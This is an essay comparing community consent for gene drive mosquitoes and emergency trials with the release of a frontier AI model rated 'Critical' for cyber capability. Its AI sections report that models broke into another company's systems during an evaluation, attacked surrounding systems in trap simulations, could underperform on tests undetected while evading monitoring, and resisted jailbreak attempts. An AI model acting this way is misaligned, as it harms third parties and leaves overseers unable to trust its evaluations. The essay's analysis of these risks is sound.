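# Community consent in gene drive research and emergency trials, and what it offers frontier AI

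## Why individual consent fails for gene drives, emergency trials and frontier AI

Informed consent is a person's free and knowing agreement to something another party proposes to do to them. Codes of ethics for medical research have normally required it for experiments on people since the 1940s. A researcher asks people before exposing them to a risk, and does not expose anyone who refuses. This works only if the researcher can find the person, the person can answer, and the answer changes what happens to them.

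Two fields have had to work without at least one of those conditions. Biologists hope to release mosquitoes carrying a gene drive, a genetic element that spreads itself through a wild population, and the insects' descendants will reach households that refused as easily as those that agreed. Emergency physicians test treatments on people whose hearts have stopped and who cannot consent. Both groups have developed substitutes for individual consent, such as public meetings, surveys, collective agreements and rules for stopping early, with mixed results. The companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, now create risks for people who have never used their products. How many of these substitutes could work for frontier AI depends first on why individual consent fails, and the reason differs in each case.

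### Consent, acceptance and legitimacy

Bioethicists usually split informed consent into four parts. Disclosure means the researcher tells the person what will happen and what harms or burdens it may bring. Understanding means the person takes this in. Capacity is the ability to weigh the information and decide, which someone in a coma lacks. Voluntariness means nobody has forced or manipulated the decision. If any part is missing, there is no consent, even if the person has signed a form. The World Health Organization (WHO) drew on the same ideas in its 2014 guidance on testing genetically modified mosquitoes. Singh (2019), in *Informed consent and community engagement in open field research*, quotes the WHO definition, which requires that research subjects hear of "all risks, costs or inconveniences" they may bear and voluntarily agree to bear them.

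Acceptance is looser than consent. People accept a project when they go along with it, whether out of enthusiasm, ignorance or fatigue, and a pollster can measure acceptance even among people who never had a chance to refuse. A decision is legitimate when the people it affects have reason to accept it, for instance because those in charge listened to them, answered their objections and had the authority to decide. Whether a town hates a decision or stays quiet about it therefore doesn't settle whether the decision is legitimate.

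In 2016, Florida residents responded to a proposal to release modified mosquitoes against the Zika virus by signing petitions and, as Singh recounts, putting up "no consent" signs on their lawns. Under the WHO guidance, nobody had to ask them for individual consent, so it seems fairer to read the signs as disputing the project's right to go ahead at all than as refusing individual consent. The guidance leaves room for that complaint because it includes community and government permission alongside individual consent.

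### Gene drives: nobody can leave the environment

A parent has two copies of each chromosome and passes on one, so a given gene normally reaches about half of the offspring. A gene drive can reach more than 90 per cent, according to GeneBites' *Decoding Life* (2026). *Gene drives in our future* (Collins, 2018) explains how this happens in drives made with CRISPR-Cas9, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen sequence. The drive sits on one chromosome and cuts the matching place on the other. The cell repairs the cut using the chromosome with the drive as its template, which copies the drive across. An animal that inherited one copy can then pass the drive to nearly all its young, and the process repeats in them.

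A small calculation gives an idea of the speed. Suppose that 1 in 100 copies of the relevant chromosome carries the drive, that mosquitoes mate at random and that the drive does them no harm. Call this share p, and let d be the share of offspring that receive the drive from a parent with a single copy. Parents with two copies always pass it on, so the share in the next generation is:

p′ = p² + 2p(1 − p)d

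With ordinary inheritance, d is 0.5, so the formula reduces to p′ = p and the gene stays at about 1 per cent. If d is 0.9, the share rises to 3 per cent after two generations, 10 after four, 28 after six, 65 after eight and 94 after ten. A mosquito generation lasts only weeks. Real drives may well spread less effectively, because some harm the insects that carry them and populations can evolve resistance.

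Researchers could use such a drive to shrink a mosquito population or make it less able to carry disease. The potential benefit is large. Fredros Okumu, in Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos* (2026), cites WHO estimates of 282 million malaria cases and 610,000 deaths in 2024, with 95 per cent of the burden in Africa. But the ability to spread that makes a drive useful also makes it worrying. An unrestricted drive can spread to every connected population of the species, and Collins warns that its effects on ecosystems may be irreversible.

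By November 2026 nobody had released a gene drive mosquito outdoors, though that month SciDev.Net's explainer *Malaria control* (2026) described the research as nearing Africa. What the field knows about seeking permission therefore comes from work with other mosquitoes. Some teams have used modified mosquitoes that carry no drive, as in the releases in Burkina Faso. Others have released mosquitoes carrying *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that lives naturally in about 40 per cent of insect species, cannot infect humans and makes the dengue mosquito less able to transmit viruses. *Wolbachia* is probably the closer comparison, because it passes from mother to young and can spread through a population, and some biologists class it as a natural drive system.

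According to WHO, whether everyone living near a release site must be asked for consent depends on who counts as a research participant. It adopted four criteria from McRae and colleagues, and meeting any one is enough: an investigator intervenes on the person directly, intervenes deliberately by manipulating the person's environment, interacts with the person to collect data, or obtains identifiable private information about them. Villagers who give blood samples meet the last two and must consent. A household that lets researchers trap mosquitoes indoors must also consent, although its head can consent for everyone. WHO concluded that people who merely live near a release site meet none of the criteria, and Singh reports this with little objection.

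The second criterion casts doubt on that conclusion. An investigator who releases mosquitoes to reduce malaria among the neighbours is deliberately changing the neighbours' environment, so it is hard to argue that they are not the intended targets. Singh also cites the US National Academies' report on gene drives, which called for "well-informed consent" to trials that may affect communities.

Individual consent would fail even under a stricter reading. Suppose a team asks all 1,000 residents of a village and 990 agree. If the ten refusals stop the release, ten people have decided for the other 990, who go on living with malaria. If the release goes ahead, the ten live among the mosquitoes anyway. The residents have the capacity to consent, and they may understand the project and answer freely, but none of them can refuse the release for themselves alone. They could opt out only by moving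 away, and even that may not help much if the drive crosses borders.

### Emergency trials: the patient cannot answer

A woman collapses at a bus stop. Her heart has stopped pumping blood, an ambulance crew arrives within minutes, and the first electric shock fails. The crew can now give her a drug, but doctors are unsure which of the usual drugs helps, or whether any does. One trial compared amiodarone, lidocaine and a placebo in cardiac arrests outside hospital. *Public Approval of Exception From Informed Consent in Emergency Clinical Trials* (Feldman, Hey and colleagues, 2019) includes it in a list drawn from the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If the woman enters such a trial, what she receives is chosen at random.

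She is unconscious, so she lacks the capacity to consent, and researchers cannot tell her about the trial or check that she understands it. Michigan State University's *HRPP Manual Section 6-9-E* adds that even conscious emergency patients may be in shock or have no time to think, and that nobody with legal authority to speak for them is likely to be present. Researchers could not have asked her a month earlier, because no one knew she would be the patient. The best argument for such trials is that banning them would not obviously protect her, since the crew will treat her anyway, on weak evidence. The argument against them is that they use a dying stranger, who might have refused, to settle a scientific question.

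*A Census of Clinical Trials Conducted Under the US Exception from Informed Consent Rule* (Snyder and Merz, 2022) describes how US rules on consent in emergency research used to conflict. From 1963 the FDA allowed some life-saving research without consent, but the rule for most other federally funded studies permitted a waiver only where the risk was minimal. Few trials on dying patients could meet that requirement, which kept the National Institutes of Health (NIH) from funding such trials in the early 1990s. In *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996), the FDA announced a "narrow exception", now known as the exception from informed consent (EFIC).

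EFIC lets an institutional review board (IRB), the committee that must approve research on people, clear an emergency trial without requiring every patient's consent. eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* allows even placebo-controlled trials if the board finds that the listed conditions hold. Researchers must still look for a relative while there is time. They must consult the community before the trial and publicise their plans. Once the patient recovers enough, someone must tell her what happened and that she may leave the study.

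By 2018 the FDA had granted more than 40 exceptions, and the trials had enrolled over 45,000 patients. *A Systematic Review Of The Food And Drug Administration's 'Exception From Informed Consent' Pathway* (Feldman, Hey and Kesselheim, 2018) found that 96 per cent of the patients had entered without consent and that fewer than 1 per cent withdrew before the trial reached its main measurement. The low withdrawal rate is weak evidence that patients were content to take part, since those who had died, or who woke after that measurement, had little left to withdraw from. The true number of trials is also higher. Snyder and Merz searched more widely and counted 105 planned or run by April 2022, more than two thirds of them on cardiac arrest or trauma.

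Research without a signed form is common. The *Systematic review of approaches to informed consent in recent high-impact clinical trials* (2026) covers trials in two leading medical journals, one in ten of which went ahead without written consent beforehand. Those trials accounted for 93.1 per cent of all the patients, nearly 3 million people, so some of them must have been very large. EFIC is unusual because it sets consent aside in trials where the treatment may save or kill the patient.

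### Frontier AI: too many people, and no way out

Some risks of frontier AI fall on people whether or not they use the technology or agreed to it. Cyberattack is currently the most concrete example. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, grades its models under a policy called the Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the policy's "Critical" level for cyber capability if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks, or if, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target from start to finish. On 7 August 2026, the company said it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra would reach the Critical level. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra did,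 the first of its models to do so (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) later said that its test results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI had models attack Zero Energy, a mock company network it built with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models broke in on every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) adds that AISI spent five months on the network and that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, with a typical success taking 15.4 hours and costing $168.

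AISI's result calls for some caution because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no defenders were working on the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the testers intended. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, had also reached a milder verdict. It found that the model posed a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its successes did not extend to fully hardened targets. Some of the disagreement may come from the word "hardened", which has no fixed meaning. AISI's result is more recent and also covers a newer model, so it probably deserves more weight as evidence of what these models can do without safeguards or active defenders.

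Most of the people exposed are not OpenAI's customers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models changes the calculation of risk "for all organisations". *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen AI-assisted attacks increase since September, and that cheap open-weight models had contributed. Developers publish the trained parameters of these models, so nobody can recall the copies. The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, so the rise does not prove that "Critical" capability has reached criminals. But a patient whose clinic loses its records to such an attack may never have used a chatbot, and refusing to use AI would not have protected them.

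It would be impossible to ask everyone in that position for consent, and disclosure would be unreliable even if it were possible. Within 25 days, OpenAI went from being unable to rule out "Critical" capability to declaring it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected its network "to hold for a lot longer". If even the testers are surprised, it is hard to see what an honest consent form would contain.

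The risk also starts before there is any product to refuse. In July 2026, during an internal evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI therefore treats unauthorised actions by its models as a danger during development as well as after release. The company also used its own framework to decide that Astra was safe enough to release.

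### The three cases side by side

A patient in an emergency trial is often only temporarily unable to consent. Researchers can consult people like her beforehand and give her a say if she wakes, which together come close to consent. Villagers facing a gene drive release can discuss it, bargain and refuse from the start, but only as a group. Neither approach transfers easily to frontier AI, because the people at risk don't belong to a single community and most will never learn that a particular model put them in danger.

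Governments license power stations and roads without getting consent from everyone affected, and an elected government's approval may be all the permission anyone can reasonably demand. This argument has considerable force, but a government answers only to its own voters, while gene drives can cross borders and cyberattacks routinely do. WHO did not think a state's permit was enough for mosquitoes and asked for the community's agreement as well.

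It also matters whether the people who bear the risk are the ones who could benefit. An EFIC trial must offer the patient a prospect of direct benefit, but Feldman and colleagues found that of 24 trials designed to show that a new treatment was better, only two succeeded. Later patients benefit from the failures too, because doctors learn what to avoid. With malaria gene drives, the communities exposed to the risk are largely the ones that would benefit. With frontier AI the two groups overlap much less, although defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws.

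| | Gene drive mosquitoes | Emergency trials under EFIC | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the risk | People around the release site, and possibly in neighbouring countries | The enrolled patient | Anyone who depends on networked systems, user or not |
| Who benefits | People exposed to malaria, often the same communities | Perhaps the patient, more surely later patients | Developers, investors and users, including those who defend networks |
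| Reversibility | Doubtful once a drive spreads; researchers are working on drives that stay local | Researchers can stop the trial and the patient can leave, but nobody can undo a dose or a death | A company can switch off a model it hosts; nobody can recall open weights or undo an attack |
| Who regulates | National agencies, under rules that assume containment | The FDA, with IRBs that approve and oversee each trial | Largely the developer, under its own framework, alongside laws that differ by country |
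| Who pays | Mainly charitable foundations and public research agencies | Public funders such as the NIH, and makers of drugs and devices | Developers and investors pay for the models; everyone else pays for their own defences |

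## Testing whether an activity may go ahead without individual consent

Some projects put so many people at risk that nobody could get consent from all of them. A short argument sets out the difficulty:

1. It is wrong to expose people to a serious risk unless they consent.
2. A project that exposes thousands of people will never get consent from every one of them, because some will refuse and others cannot answer.
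3. So either all such projects are wrong, or something other than individual consent can justify some of them.

Hardly anyone wants to forbid every project that lacks the individual consent of everyone it affects, since a ban would cover dams and airports as well as gene drives. People disagree about what can stand in for that consent. Philosophers have proposed general principles, and emergency medicine has a precise legal test. Gene drive researchers mostly argue that people who live near a release are not research subjects in the first place.

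### What could replace consent

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping a canal bridge that has begun to lift, at a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks the passengers, whereas the head of an AI company who releases a model that might escape human control has asked almost nobody.

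Häggström nonetheless rejects requiring everyone to agree. If each person had a veto, no large project could go ahead, and the technical progress that made societies rich would stop. But it is misleading to call the arrangement informed consent when people have no veto, because they cannot opt out. Häggström thinks developers instead need democratic consent from voters who understand the risk and have had a chance to vote on it, but saw no sign of such an election in 2025.

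A patient's veto over medical treatment is an unusual power. It lets one patient with no training overrule any number of doctors, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* observes. This veto is easier to defend than one over a gene drive, because only the patient who refuses goes without the treatment.

Another argument is that a small enough risk needs no consent. Häggström would not object to a 10⁻³⁰ chance of catastrophe, since crossing a street may carry more risk. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people is harder to dismiss, because it comes to 8,000 deaths on average (8 × 10⁹ × 10⁻⁶), although Häggström is wary of relying on such averages when a tiny probability is multiplied by an enormous loss. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that a risk of extinction below 2 per cent would not be reason enough to halt AI, partly because AI might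 save people from other dangers. Häggström warns that a developer could apply the 2 per cent to each new model separately. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving n releases is 0.98ⁿ, which drops below one half at the 35th release. The risks are probably not independent, because developers learn from each model, but any limit still has to cover the whole series. It also remains unclear who should set the limit, since people who would accept only 0.1 per cent would be exposed to the same risk as those who, like Aaronson, would tolerate more.

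Utilitarian and rights-based theories both have trouble determining which risks people may impose on others. Utilitarians weigh total gains against total losses, so a large enough gain for one person can justify any loss to another. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia entry, adds that on this view it makes no difference whether people accept a danger for themselves or impose it on others. Rights-based theories have the opposite problem of potentially forbidding too much. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a probability of harm must be for someone to be allowed to impose it. If no probability is small enough, nobody may drive. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder weighs a right not to face risks of relevant harm without sufficient reason against a limited right to act in ways that put others at risk. Some risks would damage people's well-being too much if everyone could impose them, while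 banning others would restrict freedom too much. Driving is presumably a risk that a free society has to allow. It is less obvious whether the same is true of a new technology, and the people who want to release it have an interest in the answer.

Hansson (2003) proposes a test that is easier to check in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*. He argues that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that others may override it if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. For example, drivers endanger one another, but each gains from being allowed to drive. A malaria gene drive could plausibly pass, since its risks and benefits fall largely on the same villages. Frontier AI is harder to judge because a developer can always say that AI will eventually benefit everyone, and if that is enough, Hansson's test excludes very little.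 The rule for emergency trials is much stricter about what counts as a benefit.

### The eight conditions for an emergency trial

A trial can use the exception from informed consent (EFIC) only if it meets all eight conditions that the FDA's 2013 guidance for review boards draws from the rule. The reasons below come partly from the FDA's 1996 answers to critics and partly from how the rule works.

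| Condition | Reason for it |
|---|---|
| The patient's life is in danger and treatment is urgent | Waiting until the patient can answer would not keep her safe |
| Available treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory | Researchers should not gamble with a patient whom doctors already know how to treat well |
| Only valid scientific evidence can show whether the new treatment is safe and works | A study that cannot answer its question exposes patients for nothing |
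| The patient's medical condition prevents her from consenting | The exception is for people who cannot answer, not for people who would refuse |
| Treatment must start before a legal representative can consent | If there is time to ask someone entitled to speak for her, researchers must ask |
| Researchers have no reasonable way to identify likely patients in advance | If they can find likely patients, they must ask beforehand and enrol only those who agree |
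| Taking part offers the patient a prospect of direct benefit | Researchers may not use a patient purely for the sake of others |
| The trial is not practicable without the exception | If consenting patients can supply the answer in reasonable time, researchers must turn to them |

One recent trial easily meets the test for going ahead without individual consent. Doctors who put a breathing tube into a critically ill patient first give a sedative, usually ketamine or etomidate. *Community consultation and public disclosure for the Randomized Trial of Sedative Choice* (Lewis, Israel and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of the two drugs in 2,365 patients. Each patient needed a sedative within minutes and would have received one anyway, so the trial added little risk, if any.

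### Would the release of GPT-6 Astra pass?

On 3 September 2026, two days after announcing the "Critical" rating, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Selected organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT users and software developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the most advanced cyber functions for a smaller group of testers. When the eight conditions are applied to this case, opening Astra to anyone who pays takes the place of the experimental treatment, and the people who depend on systems that Astra could help someone attack take the place of the patients.

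**The requirement of danger to life is not met.** The FDA calls a condition life-threatening only when death is likely unless something interrupts its course. Stroke and head injury count, even though the patient may live for a long time. Cyberattacks on hospitals can kill, but nobody has shown that ordinary users of banks and clinics faced a comparable danger in September 2026. A general release also creates some danger.

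OpenAI has a better case on the requirement that no satisfactory alternative exists, which is met for some defenders but not for a general release. The FDA's guidance counts a treatment as unsatisfactory if it works only partly, acts too slowly or is impractical where patients need it. Human testers and older models miss many software flaws, and Astra finds more. In OpenAI's tests on 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, Astra took control of the program far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

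However, OpenAI could have limited Astra to the people who repair widely used software, and for a few days it more or less did. General release adds surprisingly little to defence, because OpenAI blocks the riskiest cyber work for ordinary customers and expected its safeguards to hinder some legitimate defenders too. The best counterargument is that a small hospital may never get onto a list of trusted organisations, which is a good reason to lengthen the list but not obviously a reason to sell access to everyone.

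**The need for valid evidence is not met.** An EFIC trial must be able to settle whether a treatment is safe and effective. Releasing a model does not meet that standard just because some facts about it emerge only when millions of people use it, as when users kept discovering new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release, which Häggström notes. OpenAI announced a launch with monitoring but no comparison between groups. It could have come closer to the standard by giving randomly chosen groups of organisations access before others, then comparing how many flaws the groups repaired and how many attacks they suffered.

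**The inability-to-consent condition is not met as written.** The people at risk from Astra are conscious. There are too many of them for OpenAI to ask, which is a real obstacle, but the rule doesn't cover it. The difference matters because, in 1996, some critics feared that researchers would skip consent where they expected a refusal. The Indian Health Service, which provides health care to Native Americans and Alaska Natives, distinguished between families who had no telephone and families who distrusted research. It accepted an exception only where researchers could not reach the family. The FDA agreed, and said it would not consider a rule that waived consent from people who would refuse if asked.

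A developer therefore can't treat silence as agreement. Häggström cites polls in which many people in Western countries said they want to slow the race to superintelligence, though the polls were not about Astra. Later acceptance doesn't count as consent either. The FDA refused to call approval after treatment "deferred consent" because the patient never had a chance to prevent the treatment. People who get used to a model after its release likewise had no chance to prevent the release.

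If the condition were rewritten so that a very large number of people counted as an inability to consent, almost every big industrial project would meet it. Only the other seven conditions could then rule a project out.

**The release does not meet the condition that there be no time to ask a representative.** In an EFIC trial, researchers must work out from scientific evidence how long they have before the treatment becomes useless, and try to reach a representative within that time. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first public warning of a possible "Critical" rating, and its announcements give no date after which the release would have come too late. More seriously, no government or other body could have given or refused consent for everyone at risk.

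Frontier AI meets the condition that the people affected cannot be identified in advance. For example, nobody could list the patients of a clinic that an unknown attacker will choose next year. The organisations that run hospitals, power grids and payment systems are much easier to identify, and developers can warn them or ask their views. Meeting this condition therefore excuses a developer from asking individuals, but hardly from consulting these organisations.

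**The general release does not meet the direct-benefit condition.** An EFIC patient need not be certain to benefit, but the FDA wrote that researchers must be able to say honestly that they are giving her a promising treatment for her own sake, and not only for science, later patients or the community. A patient in the comparison group receives the usual care, so the trial leaves her no worse off. A general release has no comparison group, and it exposes everyone who depends on vulnerable software at once, including people who gain nothing from Astra.

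Bystanders can benefit, though. During the V8 tests, Astra found two previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI began reporting them to the software's maintainers. Once the maintainers fix the flaws, everyone who uses the software will be safer, whether or not they have a ChatGPT account. This is about as close to a direct benefit as a non-user can get, but it came from testing before release. It therefore supports letting skilled defenders use the model but does little to support selling it to the public.

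The rule also requires that earlier studies, usually in animals, support the hope of benefit, and that the risks be reasonable. OpenAI ran the equivalent of such studies. In a set of attempts to trick the models into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. In a simulation with traps for models that attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their task, GPT-5.6 Sol went for the traps in 56 per cent of runs and Astra in none. These are large improvements, but a determined attacker can keep trying until one request gets through.

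Unlike laboratory animals, AI models can deliberately underperform on tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could do this undetected in adversarial tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, though OpenAI found it better behaved overall than its predecessor. Häggström argues that such deception makes pre-release testing circular, because the results are informative only if the model is not deceiving the testers. This objection has more force against tests that show good behaviour than against tests of capability, where a successful break-in is informative whatever the model was trying to do.

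**The requirement that the work be impracticable without the exception is not met.** Under the FDA's guidance, researchers should study consenting patients if the results would carry over to those who cannot consent, or if doing so would not unduly delay the work. A developer can learn a great deal from isolated test networks and from organisations that agree to let the model attack their own systems. Users who consent may still attack somebody else, but work inside consenting organisations exposes far fewer outsiders. A few days of restricted access was too short to find out much.

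Only the impossibility of naming the people at risk clearly counts in favour of the release. Because it fails the other conditions, OpenAI cannot defend it by comparing it to the emergencies in which doctors may act without asking. This does not prove that OpenAI was wrong to go ahead. A new model of car would fail the same conditions, but car makers don't need to claim an emergency because they sell under safety standards that public authorities set and enforce.

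The result also depends on who applies the conditions. The eCFR rule requires an institutional review board to document each finding and a physician with no other part in the trial to agree. If a board refuses, the sponsor must promptly tell the FDA and any other board considering substantially the same trial, so it cannot seek another board's approval without disclosing the refusal. OpenAI, by contrast, applied its own framework to Astra.

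### Are people near a release research subjects?

Gene drive researchers do not usually claim an emergency. *Informed consent in field trials of gene-drive mosquitoes* (Kolopack, Lavery and colleagues, 2017) starts from the purpose of consent, which is to authorise a researcher to do something that would otherwise violate a person's rights. Injecting someone with an experimental drug, for example, would normally be battery without consent. Releasing and tracking mosquitoes is not aimed at anyone in particular, so people who merely live nearby have no such act to authorise.

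They think researchers may still owe individual consent when taking blood or other clinical data, when surveying people, and when entering a home or its grounds to release or collect mosquitoes while recording the location, which makes the household identifiable. These three circumstances closely follow WHO's guidance.

Even then, a review board may waive or alter the requirement. Kolopack and colleagues suspect that entering a home is more a matter of courtesy and trespass law than of research ethics. They also warn that demanding consent from everyone nearby would devalue consent and obstruct important science.

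Like WHO, they deny that a release meets the criterion about deliberately changing a person's environment, and this is the weakest part of their case. They argue that most trials will release male mosquitoes, which do not bite, and that the effect comes from competition for mates, not from contact with people. That argument works well for males that carry no drive, but a drive that spreads over generations will normally reach females, which do bite.

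Singh compares the problem with five other kinds of research. In one Pakistani malaria trial, researchers divided 180 square kilometres into nine sectors of about 2,000 people each and sprayed homes in some of them with insecticide. The residents counted as research subjects because the researchers deliberately altered their environment, but the researchers got permission from the village elders rather than from each resident. It is hard to explain why spraying people's homes makes them research subjects while releasing mosquitoes nearby does not.

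Researchers releasing mosquitoes with *Wolbachia* bacteria have also taken different approaches to consent. In Cairns, Australia, they sought written consent from households in the release areas, and 97 per cent agreed. On Tri Nguyen Island in Vietnam, they asked every household, and more than 95 per cent supported the release. In Yogyakarta, Indonesia, they secured community support and official approval, then released insects in public places near homes without asking each household. Singh considers these projects useful models for gene drives. Singh's other models are trials that assign whole communities to a treatment and trials in ordinary clinics, where researchers often don't seek consent from people the treatment affects only indirectly.

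Singh rejects two other precedents. Political scientists have sent voters information, sometimes under a false name, to see how it changed their behaviour, and one such experiment in Montana in 2014 caused an outcry. Researchers who seed clouds to make rain have usually neither asked the people below for consent nor consulted them. But several of the projects Singh recommends also lacked individual consent. The good examples differ from the bad ones because researchers involved the community, so the argument has to rest on that involvement. A precedent shows only that researchers have done something before, and the risks vary greatly between sending a campaign leaflet, spraying a wall and releasing a gene drive that may spread across a continent.

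The international research guidelines that Singh quotes let an ethics committee waive consent if the research would be impracticable without the waiver, has important social value and poses no more than minimal risk. A gene drive release could meet the first two requirements, but its team would struggle to show that the risk is minimal before anyone has released a drive outdoors. An AI model rated "Critical" could not meet the risk requirement.

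The approach of Kolopack and colleagues gives an odd result when applied to AI. A user who fills in a developer's questionnaire, or whose conversations its researchers study in identifiable form, may be a research subject. Someone whose hospital loses its records to an attacker using the same model is not, because no researcher dealt with that person. The definition depends on a person's relationship with the researcher, not on how much danger they face. It was a sensible way to decide who should sign a form, but it doesn't follow that bystanders are owed nothing. Kolopack and colleagues don't claim that it does. They call fair and legitimate authorisation of a release a critically important question, in which individual consent has a narrow role.

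### An experiment on society or a product launch

In *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Linnet Taylor argues that companies are experimenting on society without the checks that medicine adopted after the abuses of the twentieth century. Taylor wants authorities to widen the definition of experimentation to cover digital testing on people who may not know it is happening. Software firms got used to releasing unfinished products in "continual beta" and watching what people did with them. Taylor thinks generative AI goes further because companies build it into the basic layers of other software, where people can hardly avoid it. Students and lawyers misused it before their institutions had rules, and regulators left much of the responsibility for safety with individuals.

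There is also a reasonable case for calling a release an ordinary product launch. A researcher sets out to answer a question and generalise from the answer, while a company sets out to sell something. All companies learn from their customers, but that doesn't make every sale an experiment. OpenAI's monitoring of Astra also has an obvious protective purpose, and monitoring for safety is not in itself research.

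There is some truth both in calling an AI release an experiment and in calling it a product. Developers openly say they will adjust safeguards as they learn from use, but most are not running anything a scientist would recognise as a controlled study. The label matters much less than either side suggests. If a release is an experiment, bystanders still cannot give individual consent to it. If it is a product, it is comparable to aircraft and medicines, whose makers need official approval before exposing the public to them.

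AI mostly lacks that approval. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, finds that the public is most vulnerable to AI risks, while responsibility lies mainly with developers and public authorities. The same is true of flying, but comparable ways of holding the responsible parties to account are missing or only beginning to appear for AI. Even assuming cost-effective precautions by companies and governments, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years above 10 per cent for five of 24 risks, a level many safety regimes would call intolerable. These figures are rough, since they agree with forecasting platforms only to within a factor of ten, but even a 1 per cent chance would be too high to leave to the seller's judgement.

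### Competition as an emergency

Developers can still claim to be in an emergency because their rivals will not wait. Their strongest argument is about defence. Other companies or states will soon have models as capable as Astra, whatever OpenAI does, and some will attack with them or release them as open-weight models. Defenders can protect people only by repairing software first, which requires a model at least as good as the attackers', and each month of delay reduces their lead. On this argument, the public is already in danger and waiting does not keep it safe, so a release is closer to a treatment than to a new threat.

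This argument is serious and has the same structure as the case for an emergency trial. OpenAI was surely right to say in August that better models help both attackers and defenders. Cheap open-weight models were already contributing to attacks in Britain.

Häggström compares the reasoning "if we don't do it, someone else will" to always betraying the other player in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting, but if both defect, both end up worse off than if neither had. That reasoning may explain what companies do without excusing it. He answers the fear that China will get there first by arguing that Chinese leaders are no keener than American ones to destroy the world. This is a fair reply about extinction, but it works less well for cyberattacks, which a state may want to carry out and expect to survive.

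A developer who sees a 90 per cent chance that a rival will release an equivalent model anyway may feel responsible for only a tenth of the harm, since holding back would prevent it only one time in ten. But if ten developers all reason this way, each accepts little responsibility even though together they cause the whole harm. The chance of a rival release is high partly because the rivals are making the same calculation. An ambulance crew is in a different position because it did not cause the cardiac arrest and cannot prevent it by coming to an agreement with other crews.

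None of this shows that a developer should keep a useful defensive tool to itself. A developer that helped create a danger should still help to reduce it, but has a weaker claim to decide alone how to do so. OpenAI was also able to take time despite competition. It paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards.

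Most importantly, the emergency this argument describes calls for giving defenders the model. A developer could reply that it also needs paying customers, because only their money keeps it ahead of less careful rivals. That may well be true, but bystanders would then bear a risk so that the company could fund their protection later, and no review board could accept that as direct benefit. For the emergency claim to be convincing, the developer would have to say which rival is close, on what evidence, how long defenders need, and why giving access only to them would not be enough. Someone outside the company would then have to check the answers.

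## Working out whose agreement is needed

A researcher who cannot ask everyone has to choose whom to ask, and that choice can determine the answer. In November 2016, people in the Florida Keys voted on a plan to release modified mosquitoes against Zika. Voters in Key Haven, the suburb where the release was planned, rejected it, while voters across the surrounding county approved it. Kolopack and colleagues report that the conflicting votes stalled the local mosquito control board. Almost 170,000 people had also signed a petition that called the plan "against the wishes of the locals". That is more than twice the county's population, so most signatories must have lived elsewhere.

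The suburb, the county and the petitioners all had some claim to a say. Emergency physicians have tried to sort out such claims by asking who is likely to become a patient, and gene drive researchers by asking where the mosquitoes will go.

### Two communities in an emergency trial

The EFIC rule requires researchers to consult representatives of the communities where the trial will take place and of those "from which the subjects will be drawn" (eCFR). The FDA treats the first kind of community as a geographic area, such as a city or the region a hospital serves, and says it may also include local paramedics and emergency staff. The second is a group of people who share some characteristic that makes them, or someone in their family, more likely to end up in the trial. They need not live near one another or have met. Where the two communities differ, researchers should consult both.

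The FDA suggests identifying the people at risk by going through the records of the last 50 to 100 patients who arrived with the condition and tabulating their age, sex and ethnicity. This might lead researchers to the parents of children with neurological impairments for a trial on childhood seizures, or to teenage boys for a trial on injuries from car crashes.

A trauma trial in Baltimore and Pittsburgh shows how much the two communities can differ. Surgeons wanted to test a drastic treatment for people whose hearts stop from blood loss, only 5 to 10 per cent of whom survive. The surgeons pump cold salt water into the aorta until the body cools to between 10 and 15 degrees Celsius, which reduces the organs' need for oxygen and leaves more time to stop the bleeding. Tisherman (2018), who led the trial, explains in *Defining “Community” and “Consultation” for Emergency Research* that it took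 only patients with penetrating wounds, such as gunshots and stabbings. Almost anyone can be hurt in a car crash, but the victims of these wounds are mostly young Black men, whom researchers rarely reach through public meetings or the usual media.

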